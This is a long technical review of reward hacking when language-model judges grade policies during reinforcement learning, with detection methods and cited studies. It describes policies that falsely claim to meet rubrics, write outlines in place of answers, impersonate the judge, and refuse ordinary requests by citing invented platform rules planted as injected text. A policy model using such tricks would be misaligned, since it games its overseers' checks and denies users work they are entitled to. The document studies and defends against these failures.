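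The researchers, at Meta and New York University, compared two ways of preparing a small policy for reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the policy learns to reproduce complete answers written by a larger teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the policy writes its own responses and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. In both, only the teacher sees the rubric. Qwen3-32B was the training judge for the reinforcement learning that followed. The researchers told the judge to return true or false for each criterion and give "No explanations", so this training log contained no rationales. The training judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also returned only true or false.

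### Flagging and regrading the responses

Wang and colleagues searched responses from different training steps for phrases that mention the rubric or praise the response's own correctness, structure or length. At step 600, the search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses (75.2%) in the run that began with SFT, but only 1.7% in the run that began with distillation. They don't say how they first noticed these phrases.

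The same judge then regraded the flagged responses under new instructions to give no credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone, and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. Afterwards, the researchers removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. Responses without a flag kept their original scores.

| Stage | Mean score of all 4,096 responses |
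|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.8297 |
| Regrading under the new instructions | 0.4224 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.4040 |

The whole decline comes from the flagged responses, which lost 0.57 points each on average. About 96% of the decline came from the regrading and 4% from checking the quotations afterwards. But having to find a quotation may have stopped the judge from giving credit during the regrading. The judge received both new instructions at once, so their separate effects are unknown. The same model judged both times, so its original leniency came at least partly from its instructions and not only from a lack of ability.

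Strict instructions can also lead the judge to deny a response credit it deserves. The score of the run that began with distillation barely moved, from 0.894 to 0.889, but the judge regraded only 1.7% of those responses, so this is weak evidence of how honest responses would score under the new instructions. A better test would also apply them to a random sample of unflagged responses. In a separate evaluation, GPT-4o-mini graded every response to 500 held-out science prompts under similar rules. The 3-billion-parameter policy trained from SFT scored 0.682 and the one trained from distillation scored 0.735. The judge and prompts were different, so these scores don't refute the 0.404, but the gap between the two policies is far smaller.

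The original scores also contained a warning sign at step 600 of the SFT run, when all eight responses received full credit in 41.2% of prompt groups. The policy learns nothing from equal rewards, although a length penalty can still separate the responses. A policy that had mastered the task would produce the same pattern, so a developer has to read some of these responses to tell whether the policy has mastered the task or the judge is wrongly giving full credit.

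Groups with unequal scores can be worse. If seven responses score 1.0 but only claim to contain a derivation, and the eighth provides one and scores 0.648, the group-normalised formula gives the eighth an advantage of $-\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$ and the others +0.38 each. Training would then make real derivations rarer.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the claims came from the teacher, which they had told to maximize the rubric score. In another run they asked the teacher only for a complete answer, and the policy learned a different shortcut, which was to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to "Provide a quantitative example" and to discuss performance, and the judge awarded 30 points out of 30. The researchers needed a new search rule, which flagged any response with at least five bullet points that began with words such as "Discuss"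 or "Provide". By step 896 this rule flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

The outline rule can also flag legitimate advice, such as a list of steps that the user requested. More fundamentally, a phrase search finds only shortcuts that somebody already knows about. Regrading a random sample and requiring the judge to quote the response would be more general, because neither an outline nor an empty claim contains the content that the judge would need to quote.

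### How a quotation makes a rationale checkable

An ordinary rationale paraphrases the response, and a program can't easily test a paraphrase because many different sentences could justify it. A program can check whether a quotation appears in the response. For the GPT-4o-mini evaluation, the researchers numbered the lines of each response and had the judge copy its evidence exactly, including capitals, punctuation and spaces, and give the line number. A script then looked for that text in that line.

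The earlier headache example shows how much such a test can do. Its criterion is "Names the drug and its maximum dose", but the response never states a dose.

| Text the judge quotes | Is it in the response? | What happens to the credit |
|---|---|---|
| "Take no more than 4 grams a day." | No | The program removes it |
| "Maximum dose" (a heading) | Yes | A rule against headings removes it |
| "Do not exceed the recommended dose." | Yes | It stays until a reader notices that no dose is given |
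| "This answer states the maximum dose." | Yes | It stays unless the judge or a reader rejects the claim |

The program deals with invented content, which an ordinary rationale can hide. In the last two rows, a person still has to decide, but can do so much more quickly by comparing one sentence with one requirement instead of searching a long response for anything that might meet the criterion.

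Quotations lengthen the judge's output, which may be why developers leave them out of routine grading. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 27 criteria per rubric in the science dataset that Wang and colleagues used. With 4,096 responses per training step, that makes about 110,000 verdicts per step. The training judge could write at most 512 tokens per response, and even a 20-token quotation for each of 27 criteria would need 540. Developers can avoid most of this extra output by requiring quotations only when they regrade a sample.

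### What the quotation check misses

A sentence quoted accurately from the response can still fail to satisfy the criterion, as in the third row of the table, or be false. If a response wrongly says that the maximum dose is 40 grams, the judge can quote that sentence, and the program will find it. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses two further safeguards. A criterion earns credit only if separate checks for coverage and support both pass. A second reward comes from multiple-choice questions, built from a reference answer, that test whether the relevant facts can be recovered from the response. A response that only claims to explain something should do badly on these questions.

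Criteria about what a response leaves out are harder to verify with a quote. If a response must not recommend antibiotics, no sentence in it can prove that it doesn't. One medical rubric that Wang and colleagues print subtracts 5 points if the response doesn't advise seeking professional help when neck symptoms worsen, so the deduction depends on missing text. Their GPT-4o-mini instructions therefore let the judge label its evidence "whole_response" and quote nothing. This exemption is necessary, but the judge decides when to use it, and the script can't check those cases. A developer should count them and read some.

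A program can settle some of these criteria. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a judge that runs code to check anything computable from the text, such as word counts and forbidden terms. The judge may cite only output that the code returned. This would have exposed the claim about 7,000 words. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a set of grading rules for AI agents, accepts a scan that finds no negative numbers as evidence that none are present. Under these rules, the judge can't give credit based on the agent's own account of its work, and it should also give evidence when it marks a criterion as failed. If the evidence can't settle a criterion, the judge withholds credit and describes the fault in the rubric. But a simple scan can't establish that a medical answer is free of misleading reassurance, so such criteria still depend on the judge's reading.

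The check also misses criteria that the judge wrongly marks as unmet, because the judge supplies quotations only for criteria it marks as met. If it overlooks a dose that the response states, for example, there is no quotation to test. Even a correct quotation doesn't prove that the rationale is faithful, since the judge may have reached its verdict for some other reason and then found a suitable sentence.

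### Earlier reports of the same fault

Another team at Meta had run into this problem about a year earlier. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. In early experiments, the model's responses included phrases such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. The team saw these phrases in the responses. Their trained judge wrote a justification for each verdict, but the paper doesn't say whether anyone read the justifications to find the problem.

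They made two repairs. First, they trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728. (F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.) In the reinforcement learning stage, the judge was rewarded only for matching the human verdicts, not directly for justifying its own accurately. Second, they added two criteria to every rubric. One required a clean response without artifacts such as "very verbose self-evaluation", and the other that the last sentence not be cut off. The policy earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a single self-congratulating note could reduce the reward to 0, whereas under a weighted sum it would have led to only a small deduction.

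He and colleagues say that the new criteria fully addressed the issue, but their evidence is qualitative. In one example, a policy trained without the criteria follows each of its jokes for a kindergarten class with a note on how the joke meets the requirements. With the criteria, the notes disappear. Another example compares the trained judge with the original one on a party invitation that may contain only five exclamation marks. Under the original judge, the policy repeatedly recounts and rewrites its invitation. Under the trained judge, it writes a single clean invitation but still breaks the instruction by using ten exclamation marks.

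In an earlier project, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) read responses with unusually high rewards and sorted the recurring tricks. They based a defence rubric on two of them: praising the user's question at the start, and praising the response itself. Their judge for writing style produced a "reason" field with each score, but they don't report using those reasons in the search.

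The defence rubric has a judge copy out the offending sentence or paragraph, so a program could check a penalty the same way it would check a quotation offered for credit. Any flagged response gets no reward. This strongly discourages boasting, but it would be a poor way to measure quality, because a good derivation followed by one boast would count as worthless. In their GPT-4o-mini instructions, Wang and colleagues instead tell the judge that a boast must not cancel real evidence elsewhere in the response. Huang and colleagues report that the defence rubric allowed longer training by preventing sudden jumps in reward, though they give no figures for this.

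Looking for unusually high rewards works best early, while the trick is still rare. By step 600 of the SFT run in *OPD Before RL*, the average score was 0.83 and full marks were common, so a high score no longer stood out.

Some reward hacking can't be identified by a telltale phrase. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a generative reward model that preferred longer outputs regardless of reasoning quality. Before reinforcement learning, the developers tried to remove this bias by varying the lengths in the reward model's training data, adding adversarial examples and changing the reward model's architecture. These measures often failed once reinforcement learning began.

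The developers then monitored the bias during training, using metrics to detect outputs that grew longer and earned more reward without gains in task success or depth of reasoning. When this happened, they immediately recalibrated the reward model. They don't disclose the metrics, so other teams can't reproduce the check or judge how often it was wrong. This monitoring also needs a measure of success that doesn't come from the biased judge, which is easier to get for mathematics than for creative writing. Their report doesn't mention anyone reading the judge's rationales.

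### Counting overclaims from verdicts alone

Yang and colleagues track undeserved credit without searching for any particular trick. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger reference judge grade the same responses to prompts from outside the training data. The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria on which only the training judge gives credit:

$$\text{overclaim fraction} = \frac{\text{criteria the training judge credits and the reference judge refuses}}{\text{all criteria graded}}$$

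This measure needs two sets of verdicts and no rationales. It differs from the exploitation rate of Mahmoud and colleagues, which counts only newly credited criteria that three reference judges all refuse to credit. Using one reference judge is cheaper, but its mistakes count directly as overclaims. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini and the reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token. Running the reference judge is affordable every 20 steps but not on every training response.

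In medical training with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. As with the exploitation rate, a constant bias can't explain this change. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference judge's errors might change with the policy's style, and the curves alone can't rule this out.

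Their proposed remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every step and scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. The table gives percentages of positive-weight criteria at step 600.

| Training | Training judge credits | Reference judge credits | Overclaim | Underclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 87.7 | 48.7 | 41.5 | 2.5 |
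| Medicine, about half dropped | 87.1 | 52.3 | 37.9 | 3.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 89.5 | 46.0 | 43.4 | 0.1 |
| Science, about half dropped | 88.3 | 53.4 | 34.7 | 0.1 |

Underclaim is the reverse error, where only the reference judge gives credit. With the full rubric, the reference judge rejected almost half the credits the training judge gave (41.5 out of 87.7 in medicine). Dropout reduced overclaiming, but more than a third of all criteria in both domains were still overclaimed. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

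An overclaim fraction of 41.5% doesn't show why the training judge was wrong. A response might have only claimed to meet the criterion, met half of it or mentioned a related topic. The fraction also misses any case where the reference judge believed the same empty claim. To find the cause, a developer can regrade the responses on the overclaimed criteria and require the judge to quote them.

The cause also affects whether criterion dropout is a suitable fix. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion, such as a standard heading that earns credit for good organization, loses its reward whenever that criterion is dropped. But dropout would probably do little to discourage a sentence that persuades the judge that every requirement has been met, because that sentence still earns full marks on the remaining criteria.

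## A reasoning judge that rewarded unjustified refusals

The exploitation rate and the overclaim fraction can both stay low while a policy gets worse, if the reference judge makes the same mistakes as the training judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) describes such a case, in which a small policy received rising scores from both the training judge and a much larger reference judge. The policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and justify the refusals with invented rules.

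### The gold-standard judge and its students

The researchers needed a fixed standard of quality, so they used GPT-OSS-120B as a gold-standard judge and treated its scores as correct. The same model was the strong training judge in the Scale AI runs. It read a prompt and a response, reasoned at length, and gave a whole-number score from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of its gradings to train smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

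Some of the smaller judges learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and score, which is called distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold-standard ones.

Each finished judge supplied the reward for training policies with GRPO. The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B and trained for up to 1,200 steps on new prompts. At this stage, the gold-standard judge served only as a reference, scoring checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts.

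Preliminary runs had produced responses written to manipulate the judge, so the judges' instructions included safeguards. They marked where the response began and ended, and required the judge to consider first whether the response carried out the user's request and to treat any response crafted to win a high score as very poor.

### When the reference score fell and when it rose

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum reward of 9, while their gold-standard scores peaked and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for moving away from the original policy prevented it. In these runs, a developer comparing the reward with the reference judge's gold-standard scores would have seen the reward hacking.

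Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter distilled reasoning judges also earned almost the maximum reward, but their gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. The table compares the judges' agreement with the gold-standard judge on a fixed test set, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement before policy training | Policies' gold-standard scores |
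|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Peaked, then fell |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Peaked, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Peaked, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Rose, fastest late in training |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Rose, fastest late in training |

Agreement on the test set predicted the outcome poorly. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the gold-standard judge's scores for its policies still fell. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but only the one distilled from the gold-standard judge's reasoning trained policies that the gold-standard judge scored highly. The amount of reasoning also mattered. An 8B judge distilled from reasoning that averaged 43 tokens led to worse reward hacking than one that averaged 200, and the judge with the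 best results averaged 982.

Anyone choosing a judge from these curves would pick a distilled reasoning judge. The responses lead to a different conclusion.

### The refusals

By step 1,100, the Llama policy trained with the 4B distilled judge was refusing harmless requests, including one for an essay about habits that lead to success. In that case, the response cited a nonexistent platform policy and made up text for it that forbade exactly what the user had asked for. The response also called itself correct, in a place where a judge might mistake the claim for an outside comment. Liu and colleagues classify this response as a mix of excessive refusal, inflated self-assessment and prompt injection (planting text that another model will treat as instructions or context).

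They inspected about 100 outputs by hand and found the strategy in all of them. If those outputs were a random sample, the true share of outputs that used it was very probably above 97%, by the same arithmetic that gives $3/f$ for the number of records to read. They then rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to target this exact pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

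The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), both far more capable models. It scored only 39.1% on the harder, mostly technical prompts. The policies that started from Qwen models did not do as well as the Llama policy.

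Another Llama policy, trained by a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. Its main trick was instead to answer the question, then restate the user's request with extra requirements that the answer already met.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another company's judge would lack. Even so, the benchmark used a different judge, prompts and scoring method, and none of these exposed the problem.

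### What the persuaded judges wrote

Liu and colleagues found the refusals by reading responses. Their paper does not study rationales systematically. It includes one explanation from each of the two fooled judges, and both are informative, but it includes none from the Qwen3 judges that supplied the reward.

In the first, GPT-OSS-120B treats the invented policy as genuine, calls the refusal to write the essay correct and gives it a score of 9. It considers the instruction that a response should contain exactly what the user requested, but sets it aside because the request is supposedly forbidden. It also considers the instruction about manipulation and concludes "There's no adversarial content". Its praise for the refusal repeats the response's assessment of itself almost word for word.

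A developer who read only this rationale would probably accept it. The argument is orderly, it addresses the judge's instructions, and the score would be right if the policy existed. The rationale even includes what appears to have caused the score. But the policy appears only in the response, which a developer could discover by checking the user's prompt and the judge's instructions.

In the second example, the user asks for a short program that takes screenshots from a video. GPT-4.1 lists the policy's added requirements under the heading "User Requirements". It writes its own answer that satisfies them, then marks down o3-mini's competing program for ignoring them. Here too, comparing the rationale with the original prompt immediately exposes the error, because the user never asked for these requirements.

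This suggests checking, within a single record, where each rule or requirement the judge relies on came from. Another language model could do this in bulk, provided it receives the prompt and the judge's instructions but not the response. Requiring quotations would not be enough, since a judge can accurately quote an invented policy. However, a rule that comes only from the response may still be true. For example, a response that declines to help with tax fraud may cite a real law that the user never mentioned. The check can therefore select records to read, but it shouldn't remove credit automatically.

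The instructions told the training judges to give only a number, so anything resembling a rationale was in the reasoning before the score. A developer has to log that reasoning, because a log of only the judge's final outputs would show nines with no explanation.

### The same defence for unrelated prompts

Repetition in the judge's rationales might also have revealed the unjustified refusals, although the study didn't test this. If almost every response refuses and almost every refusal scores 9, the training judge's reasoning probably repeats thousands of times that a rule forbids the request, so the refusal is right. One such rationale is believable, but twenty of them attached to requests for things like a poem, a packing list and a spreadsheet formula are not, because very few ordinary requests break any rule.

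A developer has to compare rationales from different prompts to see the pattern. Reading only the rationales for one prompt could mislead, since a dangerous request should produce many justified refusals. Removing the topic from each rationale, as Mahmoud and colleagues did in their one-sentence diagnoses, would let the developer count how often the same reasoning recurs. The developer also needs a baseline count from early in training, because judges use stock phrases even when they are right.

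Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) saw something similar in mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a policy against a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and used known answers only to measure progress. The reward rose, but accuracy eventually fell. The policy began inserting commentary that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its responses did this. Over the run, the judge's visible evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

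The length of a judge's evaluations is easy to plot from a log, even without known answers, but it is an ambiguous signal. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a deliberately weakened judge, its evaluations became shorter under every training method, including one in which it still seemed to focus on mathematical details.

They also print an evaluation from a late stage of training, and it reads much like GPT-OSS-120B's defence of the refusal. The problem concerns nine letters that arrive in numerical order on top of a pile, from which a secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the question is how many different typing orders are possible afterwards. The policy answered $2^7 = 128$, counting which of letters 1 to 7 remain and assuming that letter 9 comes next. But letter 9 may already be finished, or may arrive at any point among the remaining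 letters. If $k$ of the first seven remain, that gives $k+2$ possibilities, and the correct total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704.$$

The judge restated the policy's argument step by step, called the reasoning "sound" and accepted 128. It did not consider when letter 9 might arrive. It also misstated the argument, writing that the secretary types letter 9 last when the response had put it first. A careful reader could catch that mistake, but the rationale gives little other sign of error to someone who hasn't solved the problem.

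Repetition can also be harmless. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), GPT-4o scored batches of responses for odd text and repeated templates. Nearly all the responses from the smallest Qwen policy opened with "Unfortunately", yet many of them were truthful. The policy had learned a style that earned high rewards whatever the content. That study examined responses, not rationales, but a developer who finds thousands of similar rationales also has to check some of the responses behind them to tell whether the repetition is harmless.

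### Would another judge have noticed?

The Meta and Yale setting was artificial. A single model defined quality, and the researchers do not report human scores for the trained policies. This matters little for the refusals, which plainly failed the user, but it is unclear how much the policies improved before the refusals took over. The policies were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and only the Llama ones did exceptionally well on Arena-Hard. The main limitation is that the most successful training judges had learned to imitate the reasoning of the only gold-standard judge. A reference judge from another company might have given the refusals a low score.

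Results from arithmetic problems suggest that taking the reference judge from a different company may not be enough. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou then gave its wrong answers to a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which accepted an answer only if all three models did. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers from before training and an average of 65% of those from after, across three runs. If this panel were the reference, the exploitation rate would count none of the wrong answers the panel accepted. Zhou had kept accuracy low by suppressing the policy's reasoning, which left unusually many wrong answers to reward.

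Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the policy's helped far more than adding judges. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when its prompt only told it to recompute the solution. This remedy could fail if the judge accepts the policy's version of the question before writing its own answer, as GPT-4.1 did when judging the screenshot program. It could also fail on essays, which have no single correct answer for the judge to compare with its own.

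Larger judges are harder to fool, at least within one model family. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on similar problems. Late in training, a Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 98% to 99% of wrong answers, while one with 7 billion accepted 47% to 54%. The larger judge did much better, but it is still a poor reference because it accepted about half of the wrong answers.

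A far stronger judge did avoid one kind of unjustified refusal. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained policies to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an accepted answer. One small judge, set to accept only answers it was highly confident in, rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. After training, the Llama policy said "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 such capitals it could name before, though none had appeared in the training questions. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal this loss. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss because the judges were unsure about the same answers.

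With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the policy didn't refuse any of these questions about capitals. The comparison is not quite fair to the small judge, because it also caused no such refusals at its normal setting, though at that setting it failed to teach the policy to hold back when unsure. Short factual questions also leave little room for an invented rule, so this result doesn't show whether a stronger judge would have rejected the refusals in the Meta and Yale experiment.

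The small judges in that study returned only a probability, so there were no rationales to read. A developer could still have found the problem in the stored verdicts by grouping the questions by kind, since a table would then show 11 rejections out of 12 correct answers. Those rejections are easy to miss among all 750 training questions.

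## Right verdicts given for the wrong reasons

The checks described so far test for wrong verdicts. A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and comparing its verdicts with a reference judge's will never reveal that. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, did not examine the credits that the reference judges agreed with, some of which may have rested on reasons that would produce a wrong verdict on another response.

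Most research on this problem concerns judges that compare two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. Such a judge is right half the time if it picks at random. If it detects the real difference in 64% of pairs and picks at random in the other 36%, it will be right 82% of the time, and 18 of every 82 correct verdicts (22%) will be due to chance.

A rationale is sound if its reasons are true, relevant to the task and sufficient for the verdict. Soundness is separate from faithfulness, which depends on whether the rationale identifies what caused the verdict. Researchers have mostly tested soundness by comparing a judge's reasons with the reasons people gave for the same preference.

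### Matching a judge's reasons to human ones

Wang, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team built such a comparison in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026). They started from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared pairs of responses and wrote down why they preferred one. They took 1,000 pairs from it, divided equally among general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the experts' comments into single points, merged duplicates, and dropped remarks that were vague or that another expert contradicted. The researchers kept only pairs with three to seven points, averaging 4.4. They checked 93 of the splits by hand and judged them accurate.

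The judge being tested lists five reasons, the most important first, and then gives its verdict. In a procedure called MetaJudge, another language model compares these reasons with a list of human points. It gives each pair of human point $i$ and judge's reason $j$ a match score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means both identify the same fault with the same evidence. A reason that is missing, contradictory or too vague to locate in the response scores 0.

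Each reason can match at most one human point, so a broad complaint such as "A ignores the instructions" can't earn credit for three separate faults. For each pair of responses, the score is the total under the best one-to-one matching $\pi$, divided by the number of human points $|H_k|$. Rationale consistency is the average over all $N$ pairs:

$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|H_k|}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

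The score is the share of human points that the judge found. A false reason affects it only by taking up a place on the judge's list, and the score doesn't depend on whether the verdict was right.

### One advertisement, two judges

In one of the test pairs, the user asks for "powerful ads for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress" with a "count limit 100". Response A offers four slogans with hashtags, while Response B offers three with emojis, labeled as under 100 characters in the heading. The experts preferred B, as did the OpenAI models o3-mini and o3.

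| Human point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, "Tips" | missed | found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | missed | missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | missed | found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | missed | found |
| Score | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

One of o3-mini's reasons was that B presents its slogans as "Under 100 Characters", whereas A doesn't mention a character count. Its other reasons included B's emojis and clear labels. Both judges chose B, so they get the same accuracy score here.

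The reason about the heading is the most worrying for training. B's slogans really are short, so accepting the heading instead of counting characters does no harm on this pair. But a policy could earn the same approval by putting that heading above 200-character slogans. Test data can't expose this weakness if every such claim in it is true, and reinforcement learning would reward the policy for making false ones. The policies in *OPD Before RL* that claimed to have met their rubrics exploited the same kind of leniency.

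### What accuracy concealed in 19 models

Wang and colleagues tested 19 leading models in this way. Even the best reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Models with similar accuracy often differed widely in consistency. For example, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro.

The measure is repeatable. The scores barely changed when DeepSeek-R1 replaced Qwen3 Plus as the model that matched the lists ($R^2 = 0.983$). The ranking of judges was also similar on 207 pairs of creative writing annotated by different people (rank correlation 0.85). Neither result shows that the human lists contain every good reason.

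Wang and colleagues call the pattern "deceptive alignment", by which they mean only that a judge gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the phrase usually describes a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Nothing in the results suggests that o3-mini intended to deceive anyone.

### Rewarding reasons and verdicts together

Developers usually train a generative reward model by rewarding correct verdicts, whatever it writes beforehand. Wang and colleagues multiplied two scores instead:

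$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The verdict score $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 if the judge agrees with the human preference and 0 otherwise. The reason score is average precision, a measure borrowed from search engines:

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{I}(k)$$

Here $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. If there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is $(1 + 2/3)/4 \approx 0.42$. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the score is $(1/4 + 2/5)/4 \approx 0.16$. The score is therefore higher when the judge puts the reasons people gave near the top. Because this score is multiplied by the verdict score, the reward is zero if the verdict is wrong or no reason matches.

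The table compares this combined reward with training on verdicts alone. The first two rows are for the larger of two judges, Qwen3-30B-A3B. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle differences despite distracting style, and JudgeBench contains hard knowledge and reasoning questions. The last two rows show the Arena-Hard-V2 scores of policies trained with each judge.

| Measure (%) | Before training | Verdicts only | Combined reward |
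|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench accuracy | not reported | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| JudgeBench accuracy | not reported | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| Policy, creative writing | 41.1 | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| Policy, hard prompts | 12.6 | 19.1 | 21.2 |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons less like human ones. The combined reward reversed this on HelpSteer3, which also supplied the training examples, but on creative writing the judge's score ended only 1.4 points above its starting level. Much of what the judge learned may therefore apply only to the kinds of fault HelpSteer3's experts tend to mention.

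The 7-point gain in creative writing is well outside the reported margins of error, while the gain on hard prompts is not. Human readers still need to check the creative writing gain, because Liu and colleagues' Llama policy did well on the same benchmark by refusing ordinary requests.

DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the flaws in each reason the judges gave. Before training, 17.8% of reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other. Verdict-only training raised this to 62.0%, and the combined reward reduced it to 0.05%. Part of that drop comes from how GPT-5 prepared the human lists. It was told to keep only problems and errors, so the lists contain almost no praise. A judge trained to match these lists would stop praising responses even if it didn't compare them more carefully.

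Training a judge only on its verdicts doesn't always make its reasons worse. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which describes a judge of recorded speech, found that this training made the judge cite more specific and accurate evidence from the audio. The effect may depend on the task or the judge's earlier training, so a developer should measure it for each judge.

### From different reasons to failed training

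A judge can score low on rationale consistency even when its reasons are sound, because the score measures whether they match the listed human ones. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a user wanted a list of fighting moves for a video-game character called Valencia. The experts noted that the worse response got the name of the setting wrong, formatted its list inconsistently and left out a section. The judge trained on verdicts alone pointed out that this response wrote "novelists" for "movelist" and misspelled the character's name as "Valcia". Both errors are real, and a reader would probably mind the second, but the judge scored 0 because neither was on the human list.

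The human points can be debatable too. In the advertisement example, three of response A's four slogans exceed 100 characters, but only because of their hashtags. If the user meant 100 words, all four comply, and a judge that read the request this way would lose a point for a reasonable interpretation. Removing praise from the lists also omits some reasons for human preferences, since people sometimes prefer a response because it does something unusually well.

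Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether mismatched reasons predict problems in *R-Align*. They trained a Qwen3-8B policy using two generative reward models with almost the same accuracy, and measured how often the rationale for a correct verdict missed the decisive reasons in a reference explanation.

| Training judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons | Policy during training |
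|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | Collapsed |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | Kept improving |

The mismatched reasons gave warning of the collapse, while the judges' accuracy and the reward, which rose steadily in both runs, did not. But the judges also differ in size and training, so comparing one pair can't establish which difference caused the collapse.

Lai and colleagues also compared seven judges. On HelpSteer3, the correlation between a judge's accuracy and the average benchmark score of the policy it trained was only 0.37. When a verdict counted only if its reasons also matched, the correlation was 0.95. One judge, RRM-32B, accounts for most of this difference. The published scores for the other six give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy alone and 0.90 when reasons must also match, and with so few judges that gap could easily be chance.

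The training experiment is a fairer comparison because both judges started from Qwen3-14B and used the same settings. The judge rewarded for verdicts alone gave mismatched reasons in 46.9% of its correct verdicts, and the policy trained with it averaged 59.4 across eight benchmarks. For the judge rewarded only when both verdict and reasons were right, the mismatch rate was 29.2% and the policy averaged 61.7. Qwen3-14B without the judge training had a lower mismatch rate (40.0%) than the verdict-only judge, but its policy did slightly worse, at 59.1.

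Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference explanations and checked whether the judges' reasons matched them. This makes its own mismatch rate of 5.6%, the lowest of any model on HelpSteer3, hard to interpret. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several valid lines of reasoning can lead to the same preference, but they consider this a minor problem in practice because strong models from other companies also had low mismatch rates.

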